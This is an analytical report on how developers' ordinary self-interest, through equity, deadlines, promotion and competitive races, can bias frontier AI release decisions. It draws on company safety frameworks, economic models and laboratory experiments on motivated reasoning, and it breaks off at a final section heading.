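# How ordinary self-interest among AI developers affects safety decisions

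## Ordinary self-interest as a source of AI risk

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, must repeatedly make safety decisions, which are choices about whether to test, delay, restrict, stop or release a model in view of its risks. The people who make these decisions have salaries, shares, hopes of promotion and deadlines, so one option usually suits them better than the others. Ordinary self-interest is normal concern for one's pay, career, standing or deadlines, without any wish to cause harm. It can bias a safety decision even in a company full of conscientious people.

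In a hypothetical case, a company has set a release date for a model. Its rules require extra safeguards, which would take about two months of work, if the model completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks. The model completes 46%, with a margin of error of six percentage points. The engineer who ran the tests suspects that a better set-up would raise the score, but building one would take two weeks and she has already delayed the release once, so she mentions it in a footnote. Her manager, who is up for promotion and has a reputation for being practical, writes in the summary that the model scored below the threshold, which is true. A colleague on the review panel wonders about the footnote but doesn't object, because he lost much of his goodwill by objecting to the last launch. With a rival preparing its own release, the chief executive reads a single page that shows no disagreement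 and approves the release.

Each of the four people settled one unclear point in the convenient direction, without lying, breaking a rule or wanting anyone to come to harm. Suppose an impartial reader of the whole file would have put the chance of a serious accident at 10%, and each of the four lowered the estimate they received by a fifth. The company would then launch based on an estimate of about 4%.

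### Between malice and benevolence

Surveys of AI risk tend to sort harms by how they come about. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. The same motives for approving a model can contribute to harms in different categories, since a hasty approval can lead to criminal misuse as easily as to a malfunction.

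Writers who do discuss the developer's motives often assume either that the developer means harm or that it wants what a well-informed public would want. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) partly departs from these assumptions by describing two problems. In the "bad principal problem", whoever controls an AI system wants to misuse it. The "dangerous valley problem" involves no malice. A developer holds back a very unreliable system because it is useless to them. If the system becomes somewhat safer, the developer profits from releasing it, even though the remaining risk to everyone else still outweighs the benefit to society. The paper proposes that governments block malicious developers' access to large computing clusters. For the dangerous valley problem, it suggests licensing, so that a regulator can stop a release that carries more risk than society will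 accept.

A developer in the valley may see the risk clearly and release anyway, because other people would bear part of the harm. Ordinary self-interest can lead to the same decision, but it also influences the developer's earlier estimate of the risk.

The difference matters for anyone trying to persuade a company. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes two kinds of developer. A "rushed reasonable developer" shares the beliefs and preferences of the person worried about safety but faces constraints, such as a competitor close behind. A developer with "limited political will" cares less about the risks and makes concessions only under influence from others. Where a developer shares one's values but has different beliefs, Redwood Research recommends producing evidence of the danger, and expects the developer to be grateful for it. The manager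 in the invented case shares those values, and may well share the general beliefs about AI risk. But she misread this week's test result, and she could misread further results in the same way.

Market pressure also affects safety decisions. Some argue that it matters more than individual self-interest because investors and suppliers of computing power back only companies that chase profit, so the same model would be released on the same day whoever was in charge. But how much investor pressure affects the grade on the hacking test depends on who does the grading and what that person stands to lose. A company can change both without first changing the market it works in.

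### Who decides on a release

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are their rules on which risks they test for and what they will do at each level of risk. The table below is based on version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, and the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025. For Google DeepMind, it combines the review process described in Google DeepMind (2025) with the account of launch approvals in Google (2026).

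| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and writes up | Staff experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report | Staff run evaluations and compile reports on capabilities and safeguards | Staff prepare safeguards and a safety case, an argument that severe risks are acceptably low |
| Reviews | Colleagues give feedback; usually trusted outsiders do too | A Safety Advisory Group assesses the reports and makes a recommendation | A corporate governance body reviews the safety case |
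| Decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The Launch Review forum approves model releases |
| Oversees | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some directors, hear of the decision afterwards | The board's safety committee can review decisions, and the board may reverse them | A council of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors sits alongside the launch reviews |

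The one exception to Anthropic's order of events is that the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the same risks anyway.

The OpenAI column may already be out of date. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its risk management in May, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting it by August. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Google DeepMind also issued a newer framework, version 3.1, in April 2026. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the framework's governance section is thin and that the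 company still relies on its own judgement.

The staff who run the tests mostly stand to gain from finishing the job and meeting the deadline. Production pressure, meaning pressure to deliver on time or at low cost, makes another two weeks of testing look like an obstacle. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Those who interpret the results have more money and standing at stake. For example, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, whose work directly informs release decisions, at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

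Reviewers depend on the goodwill of the people whose plans they review. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and may reappoint them. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group can't delay a launch by withholding its opinion. The group commits to recommending measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI says the short terms bring in fresh perspectives, which is a sensible reason, but they also mean that a member who recommends a three-month delay is advising the same people who will choose next year's members.

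For a company's leaders, a launch brings revenue, prestige and a better position for raising money, while a refusal has to be explained to investors. The board is less directly exposed to the deadline. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI, the company has also agreed that its directors may consider only its mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The same group writes that the board's safety committee "supposedly" has the power to halt a release. Even a disinterested board depends on the information others send it. In the invented case, the engineer's footnote never reached the chief executive. This is a small example of structural secrecy, in which safety information fails to reach decision-makers because of how an organisation divides its work.

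Most of these positions involve a conflict of interest, in which a person who should judge impartially gains from one of the possible answers. The term is not an accusation, and someone in this situation may still judge impartially. Anthropic sets strict conflict-of-interest rules for outside reviewers. Organisations that review its Risk Reports, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those individuals may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. The procedures set no matching conditions for the staff who draft, comment on and approve the reports, and a company that pays its staff in shares could hardly forbid them a financial interest in it. It could give these tasks to different people. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promised feedback from "separate internal reviewers", but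 in version 3.4 the company undertakes only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback". OpenAI has begun to bring in outside assessors, including the evaluation organisations METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) provides for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

### What Anthropic's share offering put at stake

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and the offering shows unusually clearly how much money is involved. The company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, and they closed the first day at $97.17, for a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic itself sold about 956 million of those shares (Ortutay, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026), so nearly all of the $81 billion went to the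 company. Employees gained because the shares they already held now had a market price.

Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, plus other equity equivalent to over 1.1 billion shares, according to securities filing figures in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) puts the total at an estimated $232 billion at $83 a share, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. Early staff raise that average. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 people hold more than $10 million and 600 hold more than $100 million, while Fore cites a count of at least 400 people above $100 million. If the 2,800 figure is right, the median employee holds about $10 million.

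For that employee, a 1% change in the share price is worth about $100,000, and the first day's 17% rise was worth $1.7 million. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company published its 2026 earnings. They had to keep more than half for later, so they still had a reason to care about the price. Shares that have not vested, meaning they do not yet belong to the employee, are a further reason to stay and to remain on good terms with the company. The seven founders held about $19.9 billion each and have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. That would still leave each with around $4 billion, and donors may also want their gifts to be large.

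The company has its own reasons to keep selling. According to Ortutay, it has signed leases and other deals that commit it to spending $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years, including $70 billion within twelve months. Delaying a model would postpone the revenue that is supposed to pay for this.

Shares also give staff a reason for caution, since a disaster could ruin the company, but this incentive is weaker than it sounds. For an employee with $10 million in shares, a 1% chance that an accident wipes out the company is an expected loss of $100,000, which a 1% rise in the share price would offset. Harm to people outside the company adds to that expected loss only as far as courts, customers or regulators make the company pay for it.

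These figures do not measure how much equity affects anyone's judgement. A tester's interpretation of one result barely changes the value of a trillion-dollar company, but it may well determine whether her team meets its deadline, and the deadline could easily influence her more than her shares do. Someone with millions in saleable shares can also afford to resign in protest. AI company employees disagree about how much their equity sways them.

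### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose a company releases a model that proves more dangerous than its staff had judged. They may have weighed the evidence fairly and still been wrong, as people working with immature tests often are.

Alternatively, ordinary self-interest may have distorted the judgement, most likely through motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence, often unknowingly, in a way that favours the conclusion one would like. People who do this rarely feel that they are cheating. For example, a tester who gets an alarming score looks for a bug in the test, finds one and corrects it, but she doesn't look for bugs after a reassuring score. Every correction she makes is legitimate, and the bias comes entirely from checking only the alarming results.

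The remaining possibility is deliberate disregard. The usual example is the amoral calculator, a decision-maker who knowingly breaks safety rules when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost. Like the tester, the calculator need not want the harm, but the calculator knows that the rules are being broken. A larger fine or a better chance of detection should therefore change the calculator's decision-making. The motivated reasoner makes no such calculation because she believes that she is following the rules.

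Honest errors should fall on both sides, with some models held back needlessly and others released too soon. Self-interested errors should tend to favour the person making the decision. Deliberate disregard should produce errors in the same direction as self-interest, so direction alone cannot distinguish the two. But disregard should also leave signs of knowledge or concealment, such as a memo describing the danger, a figure that differs between the internal and public reports, or an instruction to keep something out of writing.

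One case is weak evidence of self-interest, as some invented numbers show. Suppose half of honest errors are towards release, compared with 80% of self-interested errors. A single error towards release is then 1.6 times as likely under self-interest as under honest error, so a reader who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should put the probability of self-interest at 62%. If eight errors out of ten are towards release, that pattern is almost seven times as likely under self-interest, and the same reader should reach 87%. This second calculation assumes that the ten errors are independent, which errors by the same team using the same tests are not.

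Real records are harder to interpret, partly because a premature release can end in a visible accident while a needless delay leaves nothing to investigate. Known failures will therefore include more mistaken releases than mistaken delays, even if everyone judged honestly. Tests may also understate what models can do for purely technical reasons, as the engineer in the invented case suspected of hers, which would also skew honest errors towards release. A better method is to give the same evidence to people with different stakes and see whether their conclusions differ. This requires establishing beforehand what each person stands to gain, because not everyone gains from release. A third-party auditor (an assessor from outside the company, whoever pays) may win more business by finding danger, and a safety researcher may build a reputation by doing so.

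Evidence that a decision-maker knew about a risk also needs careful interpretation. After an accident, investigators can nearly always find somebody who raised a warning, but the decision-maker may never have seen it, or may have seen it among many others that came to nothing. Secrecy can have innocent reasons. Anthropic lists trade secrets, personal privacy and the risk of helping attackers among its reasons for redacting reports, and readers can't tell from a blacked-out page which reason applied. People sometimes break a written rule openly because everyone around them has stopped noticing it, a pattern known as the normalisation of deviance. A single release also involves many people. In the invented case, if the engineer had misread her data, the manager had rounded in her own favour and the chief executive had known about the footnote and ignored it, all three explanations would apply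 to the same release.

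## Formal models of how small incentives change a release decision

In the dangerous valley problem, a company releases a model that society would want it to hold back, because the company would bear only part of the harm. A short calculation shows how far the company's judgement can be from society's.

### Harm to third parties

Suppose a release would earn a company $1 billion but carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $500 billion of damage. The company is worth $50 billion, so it can lose no more than that. If it cares only about money, it releases the model when its gain exceeds p times its own loss, where p is the probability of the accident. Its expected loss is 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion, so it releases. The expected loss to society as a whole is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, which exceeds the gain, so holding the model back would be better for society.

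The company goes ahead whenever p is below 2%, while society would want it to do so only when p is below 0.2%. Between those two figures, better testing doesn't help, because the company already knows the risk and accepts it. The size of the disaster doesn't affect the company's decision either, because its expected loss would still be $0.5 billion if the damage were $5 trillion.

Shavell (1986), in *The judgment proof problem*, found that injurers who can't pay for all the harm they might cause engage too much in risky activities. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies that deploy AI systems that attackers might breach. If outsiders lose e times as much as the company does, a planner acting for society faces the same problem as the company, but with the loss multiplied by 1 + e. In the paper's example, e is 9, so the planner counts ten dollars of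 harm for each dollar the company counts. The planner never deploys more than the company would, and often deploys less.

The example assumes that the company's $1 billion is the whole benefit of the release. If customers gained another $9 billion, the company would capture a tenth of the benefit and bear a tenth of the harm, so the choice that was best for the company would also be best for society. The problem arises only when a company's share of the benefit is larger than its share of the harm. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that this is true of AI companies, which capture large private gains while catastrophic risks aren't priced into their release decisions. That is plausible for the worst accidents, whose cost could exceed any company's value, but less obvious for everyday failures that mostly inconvenience paying customers.

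### Rewarding what is easy to measure

A release decision also depends on how well the staff have looked for danger. A team that tests a model has to search hard for dangerous abilities and finish by the release date. The employer can see whether the report arrived on time, but can't easily tell whether a reassuring report reflects a safe model or a careless search.

Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that rewarding the visible part of a job can damage the rest of it. In their model, a worker divides limited attention between several tasks, and a bonus for one task draws attention away from the others. Their main example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores, which may lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. They also mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test to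 improve her own performance rating.

If the worker doesn't mind financial risk, the best bonus for an hour of measured work equals the value of that hour minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose an extra hour spent on meeting the deadline is worth $100 to the company but takes half an hour from a safety search worth $300 an hour. The best bonus is $100 minus $150, which is negative, so the company should pay no bonus for speed even though it values speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that if a job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the employer should pay a fixed wage, however accurately it can measure everything else.

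These results depend on the tasks competing for the same attention. If better testing software made the work both faster and more thorough, a reward for speed could also improve the search. The fixed-wage result also requires staff who will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and divide their time as the employer asks. A fixed salary wouldn't remove every incentive at an AI company, where people may win promotion by finishing on time.

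The employer in this model chooses the bonus sensibly, so it would avoid one that ruined work it cared about. The model therefore explains poor safety testing only if the company misjudges how much work the bonus displaces, or if it undervalues the search for dangers because outsiders would bear most of the harm from a missed one. Holmstrom and Milgrom propose giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else. An AI company could make one engineer responsible for the deadline and another for the search.

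### Races between companies

Competition gives a company another reason to hurry. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely.

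Armstrong and his co-authors call e "enmity", but even a company with no hostility toward its rivals has an e above zero if it would rather have the revenue and prestige itself. The number µ measures how much capability matters. When µ is large, a team gains little by cutting safety.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is greater than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

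With two teams and µ equal to 1, there is no risk of disaster if e is at most 0.5, meaning each team values a rival's success at least half as much as its own. The probability of disaster is 17% when e is 0.6 and 50% when e is 1. With five teams, it is 60% even when e is 0.5. A modest preference for winning can create a large risk, even though every team understands the danger perfectly.

The result relies on a single winner, a direct trade-off between safety and speed, and teams that choose their safety level only once. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead give each firm a limited budget to divide between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of mental tasks. Spending on safety slows the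 firm down but lowers the chance of catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, each one races even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for it.

In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda argues that firms join the race because a catastrophe would hit them even if they stayed out. To illustrate with invented numbers, a firm that stays out faces a 20% chance that its rivals cause a catastrophe that costs it 100, so its expected loss is 20. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 22%, but if none occurs, the firm has a one-in-five chance of a prize worth 30. Its expected loss is then about 17, so it joins, even though it would prefer that nobody raced.

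Larger budgets always bring AGI sooner in this model, but they can also reduce the risk when there are few firms, because firms spend part of the extra money on safety. Limiting access to computing power could therefore increase the risk in such a market.

Economists disagree about whether a larger catastrophe would make companies more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it would not, because all players suffer the same ruin, which therefore cancels out of their decisions about when to deploy. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that it could, in a model where two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. Danger arises when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the danger is small, both firms race. If it is large enough, racing at full speed is no longer stable,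 and the firms can keep to a safe pace out of self-interest. In between, either outcome is possible. The disagreement is about whether one firm's restraint can reduce the danger, which depends largely on how its rival responds.

Whether developers can respond to each other also changes how information affects the danger of a race. Armstrong and his co-authors find that knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous. With two teams and both µ and e equal to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when each team learns its own capability. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms can respond to each other, and find that secrecy increases the danger because a firm that can hide its progress can build a lead before its rival reacts. Their assumption fits AI companies better, since the companies release models repeatedly and follow one another's progress, although they can still conceal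 what they have built internally.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much of AI companies' hurry comes from the wish to win. In his example, three competing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming work to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common speed limit chosen to maximise their joint profits, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If speed no longer helped a company win the prize, the chance would fall to 12% even without a common limit.

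Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race as fast as the scenario assumed. These figures therefore show how strong the contest would have to be to explain that speed, not that the prize is the main cause of real companies' speed. His speed limit also counts only the companies' own losses, so even a perfect agreement between them would leave out harm to everyone else.

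Competition can improve safety when companies pay for their own accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers businesses, such as travel agencies, that build chatbots on another company's model and suffer when a chatbot gives customers bad legal advice. Competition generally leads these businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The company that supplies the model may spend too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of making the model safer. Tsoy analyses only lower-impact errors, so the paper doesn't establish whether competition would help prevent a catastrophe.

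### When denial spreads

*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models people who can deceive themselves, whereas everyone in the race models sees the danger accurately. The members of a group work on a joint project and all receive the same good or bad news about it. After bad news, each member can accept it and stop working, or explain it away and continue. Denial may waste effort, but it lets a person enjoy feeling hopeful until the outcome arrives.

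Whether denial spreads depends on how one person's denial affects the others. If the project is still worth pursuing after the bad news, colleagues who ignore the news do useful work, which improves everyone's prospects and makes the truth easier to face. But if continuing does damage, each colleague in denial makes the future worse. Accepting the news then means accepting that one's colleagues are heading for disaster, which makes denial more attractive. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

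The same group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial only if (1 − q)(H − B) is less than v × (−B). Here q is the probability of good news, H and B are the project's values after good and bad news, and v is the share of each member's payoff that depends on the others' work. If q is 80%, H is 1 and B is −1, the left side is 0.4, so a group can become stuck in denial if more than 40% of each member's payoff depends on colleagues' work. Members must also enjoy hope to a moderate degree, because whatever others do, people who care little about hope face the facts and people who care a great deal about it deny them.

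Employees whose savings are in company shares have a high v. Bénabou notes that Enron's employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and that most never moved their money out, although they could have. In a hierarchy, beliefs tend to spread from managers to subordinates, because subordinates can lose their jobs through a manager's mistake, while a subordinate's mistake usually does the manager little harm.

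Denial spreads through Bénabou's mechanism only if the damage would reach the group itself. If an unsafe model would harm only strangers, one employee's denial would not make the future look worse to another. The mechanism is therefore most relevant to accidents that could ruin the company or harm its own staff.

The model also assumes that the evidence leaves room for denial and that people value hope for its own sake, although Bénabou gets similar results for people who merely prefer to learn bad news late. Some evidence from the 2008 financial crisis supports the idea of sincere self-deception. Bénabou cites research finding that mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. They would hardly have done so if they had secretly expected a crash.

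### Four small adjustments

Self-deception can also be much milder than outright denial, as in the invented case of the engineer's footnote. This hypothetical example adds a fixed threshold to that case. An impartial expert would put the chance of serious harm from a release at 20%, and the company's rules require a delay at 10% or more. The estimate passes through four layers of the organisation. Staff at each layer find the evidence slightly less worrying than those at the last did, and multiply the odds by 0.8. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25.

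| Layer | Odds passed on | Probability passed on | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial estimate | 0.250 | 20.0% | |
| Testing team | 0.200 | 16.7% | −3.3 |
| Team manager | 0.160 | 13.8% | −2.9 |
| Review panel | 0.128 | 11.3% | −2.4 |
| Chief executive's staff | 0.102 | 9.3% | −2.1 |

The chief executive sees 9.3% and approves the release, though nobody moved the estimate by more than 3.3 points.

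Random errors would rarely have this effect. Suppose each layer is equally likely to multiply the odds by 0.8 or by its reciprocal, 1.25. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so the final figure falls below 10% only if all four layers err downwards, which happens one time in sixteen. On a logarithmic scale, a shared bias grows in proportion to the number of layers, while independent random errors typically grow only with the square root of that number. Four layers therefore make the shared bias four times as large as one layer does, but the random error only about twice as large.

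The result depends on each layer adjusting the number it receives. If four biased people each read the original evidence and the company averaged their estimates, the average would be 16.7% and the company would delay the release. Averaging would reduce their random errors but not their shared bias. The result also depends on everyone being biased in the same direction. If one of the four were equally biased towards caution, the final figure would be 13.8%. A manager who knew that the testing team was usually optimistic could also correct for it.

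A bias this small changes only close decisions. It would lower an impartial estimate of between 10% and about 21% to below the threshold, but an estimate of 30% would still lead to a delay.

Biased estimates and harm to third parties can also together lead to a release that neither would cause alone. The company in the earlier example, with $1 billion to gain and $50 billion to lose, would hold back a model with a 3% chance of disaster, because it would expect to lose $1.5 billion. After four adjustments lower its estimate from 3% to about 1.25%, the expected loss falls to roughly $0.6 billion and the company releases the model. If it had to bear the full $500 billion loss, it would hold the model back despite the bias.

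### Reputation, liability and fear for one's own life

The first example uses a single figure for everything the company could lose, which hides several reasons for caution, such as losing customers or being sued after an accident. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats legal liability and damage to reputation as reasons for companies to check their AI systems, and predicts that spending on checks will fall towards the minimum if nobody has to pay for failures.

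These pressures work best against accidents that a company could survive. In the first example, the company would hold the model back only if it expected to lose more than $100 billion from an accident, which is twice what it is worth. But if the accident had a 10% chance of happening and would cost $20 billion, a company that expected to pay in full would hold the model back.

Fear of death is different because a company's value doesn't limit it. An executive who believes that a model could kill everyone has a selfish reason to be careful, but only about the most extreme accidents, and their own death is just as bad for them however many other people die. Fear of death can even be a reason to develop AI faster. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". Counting only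 the interests of people alive today, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. An executive who hoped that AI would extend their own life might accept that risk too.

Most of the race models also treat a company as a single decision-maker, so they leave out internal disagreements and staff turnover. Theory can't show how far a bonus or a deadline shifts a person's judgement. The factor of 0.8 in the four-layer example is invented, and a factor of 0.82 would have left the final estimate just above the threshold.

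## Laboratory experiments on incentives, deadlines and judgement

Experiments can measure what theorists have to assume in formal models, such as how much a person's stake in an answer shifts their judgement of the evidence. Researchers randomly assign who gains from which answer, so a consistent difference between the groups must come from the stakes. However, most of these experiments used students and stakes of a few dollars, and some well-known findings from research on dishonesty have turned out to be unreliable.

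### Judging on behalf of one side

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave 94 pairs of students the same file on a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a road accident. In each pair, one student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. They had half an hour to agree on a payment, and every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money. If they failed, a judge's ruling decided the amount. Before the talks, each student privately guessed the ruling and earned a bonus for a close guess.

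Half of the pairs learned their roles before they read the file. In those pairs, the motorcyclists' guesses were on average about $18,600 higher than the drivers', and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. The other pairs learned their roles after reading the file. Their guesses differed by about $6,900, and only 6% failed to settle.

Everyone knew their side by the time they guessed, so most of the bias must have arisen while they were reading. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes it to selective evaluation of information. A student who already knows that she is the motorcyclist notices the evidence against the driver and looks for flaws in the rest. Engineers at an AI company are usually in the same position, because they know which result would suit their team before they look at the data.

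Auditors, unlike students, are trained to be impartial. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, asked 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms to judge five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. The company's auditors approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the investor's auditors, and years of experience made no difference.

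Working for the company multiplied the odds of an objection by about 0.65. That is a larger shift than the invented factor of 0.8 in the four-layer example, although the two aren't strictly comparable, because the first concerns a yes-or-no verdict and the second an estimate of risk. The measurement is also imprecise, since the answers are compatible with a true difference of anywhere from about half a percentage point to 15 points.

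The auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice. They also had no real client and nothing to gain. The groups differed only in who had supposedly hired them.

Moore and his co-authors then tested whether people believe their own slanted judgements. They recruited 112 people through newspapers and campus flyers and put them in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, to negotiate the sale of a fictional company. After advising their clients, the agents gave the researchers a valuation that no client would see. A panel of eight professors had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent who came within $3 million of this earned an extra $3.

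The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents could only lose money by slanting their private figures, so they presumably believed them. They had some idea that their role had affected their valuations, but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

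Some agents received a fixed $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could hope for further business from the client. Their private valuations did not differ significantly between these pay schemes. But the experiment had only 56 agents, divided among three pay schemes and two sides, so each group had about nine people and only a large effect of pay would have been detectable.

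In another experiment of the same size, every agent received a fixed $9, but sellers' agents still gave higher valuations ($16.5 million) than buyers' agents ($11.3 million). Whether the agents had met their clients made no significant difference. When the researchers offered a bet on accuracy, 57% of the agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

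Self-interest may explain less of these results than it first appears to. The agents had just read their client's valuation and could have used it as a starting point for their own, although the two sides still differed after the researchers allowed for this. Moore and his co-authors suggest that arguments a person has made for a client come to mind more easily afterwards. An engineer who had spent a month preparing the case for a launch could be biased in this way even if she gained nothing from it. In that case, asking somebody else to read the results might help, but cutting her bonus wouldn't.

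### Choosing not to find out

A person can also protect a convenient belief by not looking at the evidence. In the basic version of an experiment in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), one participant chose between taking $6 while a stranger got $1 and an equal split of $5 each. Fourteen of 19 choosers gave up $1 to take the equal split.

In another version, choosers could see their own payments but not the stranger's. There was an even chance that the stranger's payments were swapped, which would make the $6 option better for both people. Choosers could click to find out which situation applied, for free, but 14 of 32 didn't. When the $6 option did hurt the stranger, only 6 of 16 chose the equal split.

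If people gave up a dollar simply because they cared about the stranger, they should have wanted to know what their choice would do. Many apparently wanted to avoid being knowingly unfair, which they could do by staying ignorant. Some may also just not have bothered to click, or worried about what the researchers would think of them. In their comment *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Larson and Capra (2009) repeated the experiment with a design that controlled for alternative explanations and kept the choices hidden from the researchers too, and they confirmed the result.

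The finding has since held up on a much larger scale. In *Ignorance by Choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. They found that 40% of people avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others, and that the option of staying ignorant reduced altruistic behaviour by 15.6 percentage points.

Dana and his co-authors also had two people choose at the same time, with the third person receiving $1 only if both picked the selfish option. Thirteen of 20 choosers picked the selfish option, compared with 5 of 19 who chose alone. Each could tell themselves that the other might prevent the unfair outcome. Members of a review panel may likewise let a doubtful report through because any colleague could still object.

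Participants in these experiments could find out without giving anything up, whereas the engineer in the invented case of the hacking test would have needed two weeks to build a better set-up. Those two weeks of work give her a respectable reason not to look and make her behaviour much harder to interpret, since an honest engineer with a tight budget might make the same decision.

### Hurry

Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, studied 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk to record in the next building. An assistant told some students that they were already late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. Walking there, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

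Five of the 8 students with time to spare (63%) offered some kind of help, compared with 10 of the 22 in the middle group (45%) and 1 of the 10 who were late (10%). The experiment is decent evidence that hurry reduces helping, but the groups were too small to show reliably by how much. With only ten late students, the true rate among hurried students could plausibly be anywhere between almost zero and 44%.

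About half of the students were on their way to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help a stranger whom two religious officials have passed by. Of these students, 53% helped, compared with 29% of those going to talk about careers. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 40 students a real benefit could easily have gone undetected. The result therefore doesn't prove that thinking about ethics fails to improve behaviour, although people sometimes cite it as proof.

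In interviews afterwards, almost all of the hurried students mentioned that the man might have needed help. Some said they hadn't realised this at the time, and Darley and Batson concluded that the hurry had kept them from seeing that they had a decision to make. Others arrived anxious and upset, and seemed to have decided not to stop. The interviews don't show how many students were in each group, because a student who had knowingly walked past a sick man had good reason to remember not noticing him.

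The students who hurried were late for somebody who was waiting for them, so they weren't simply being selfish. Darley and Batson write that "conflict, rather than callousness, can explain their failure to stop". Company deadlines work in much the same way. An engineer who cuts a test short may be thinking of her own review, but she may also be thinking of the twenty colleagues who can't go home until she has finished.

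### Falling just short of a target

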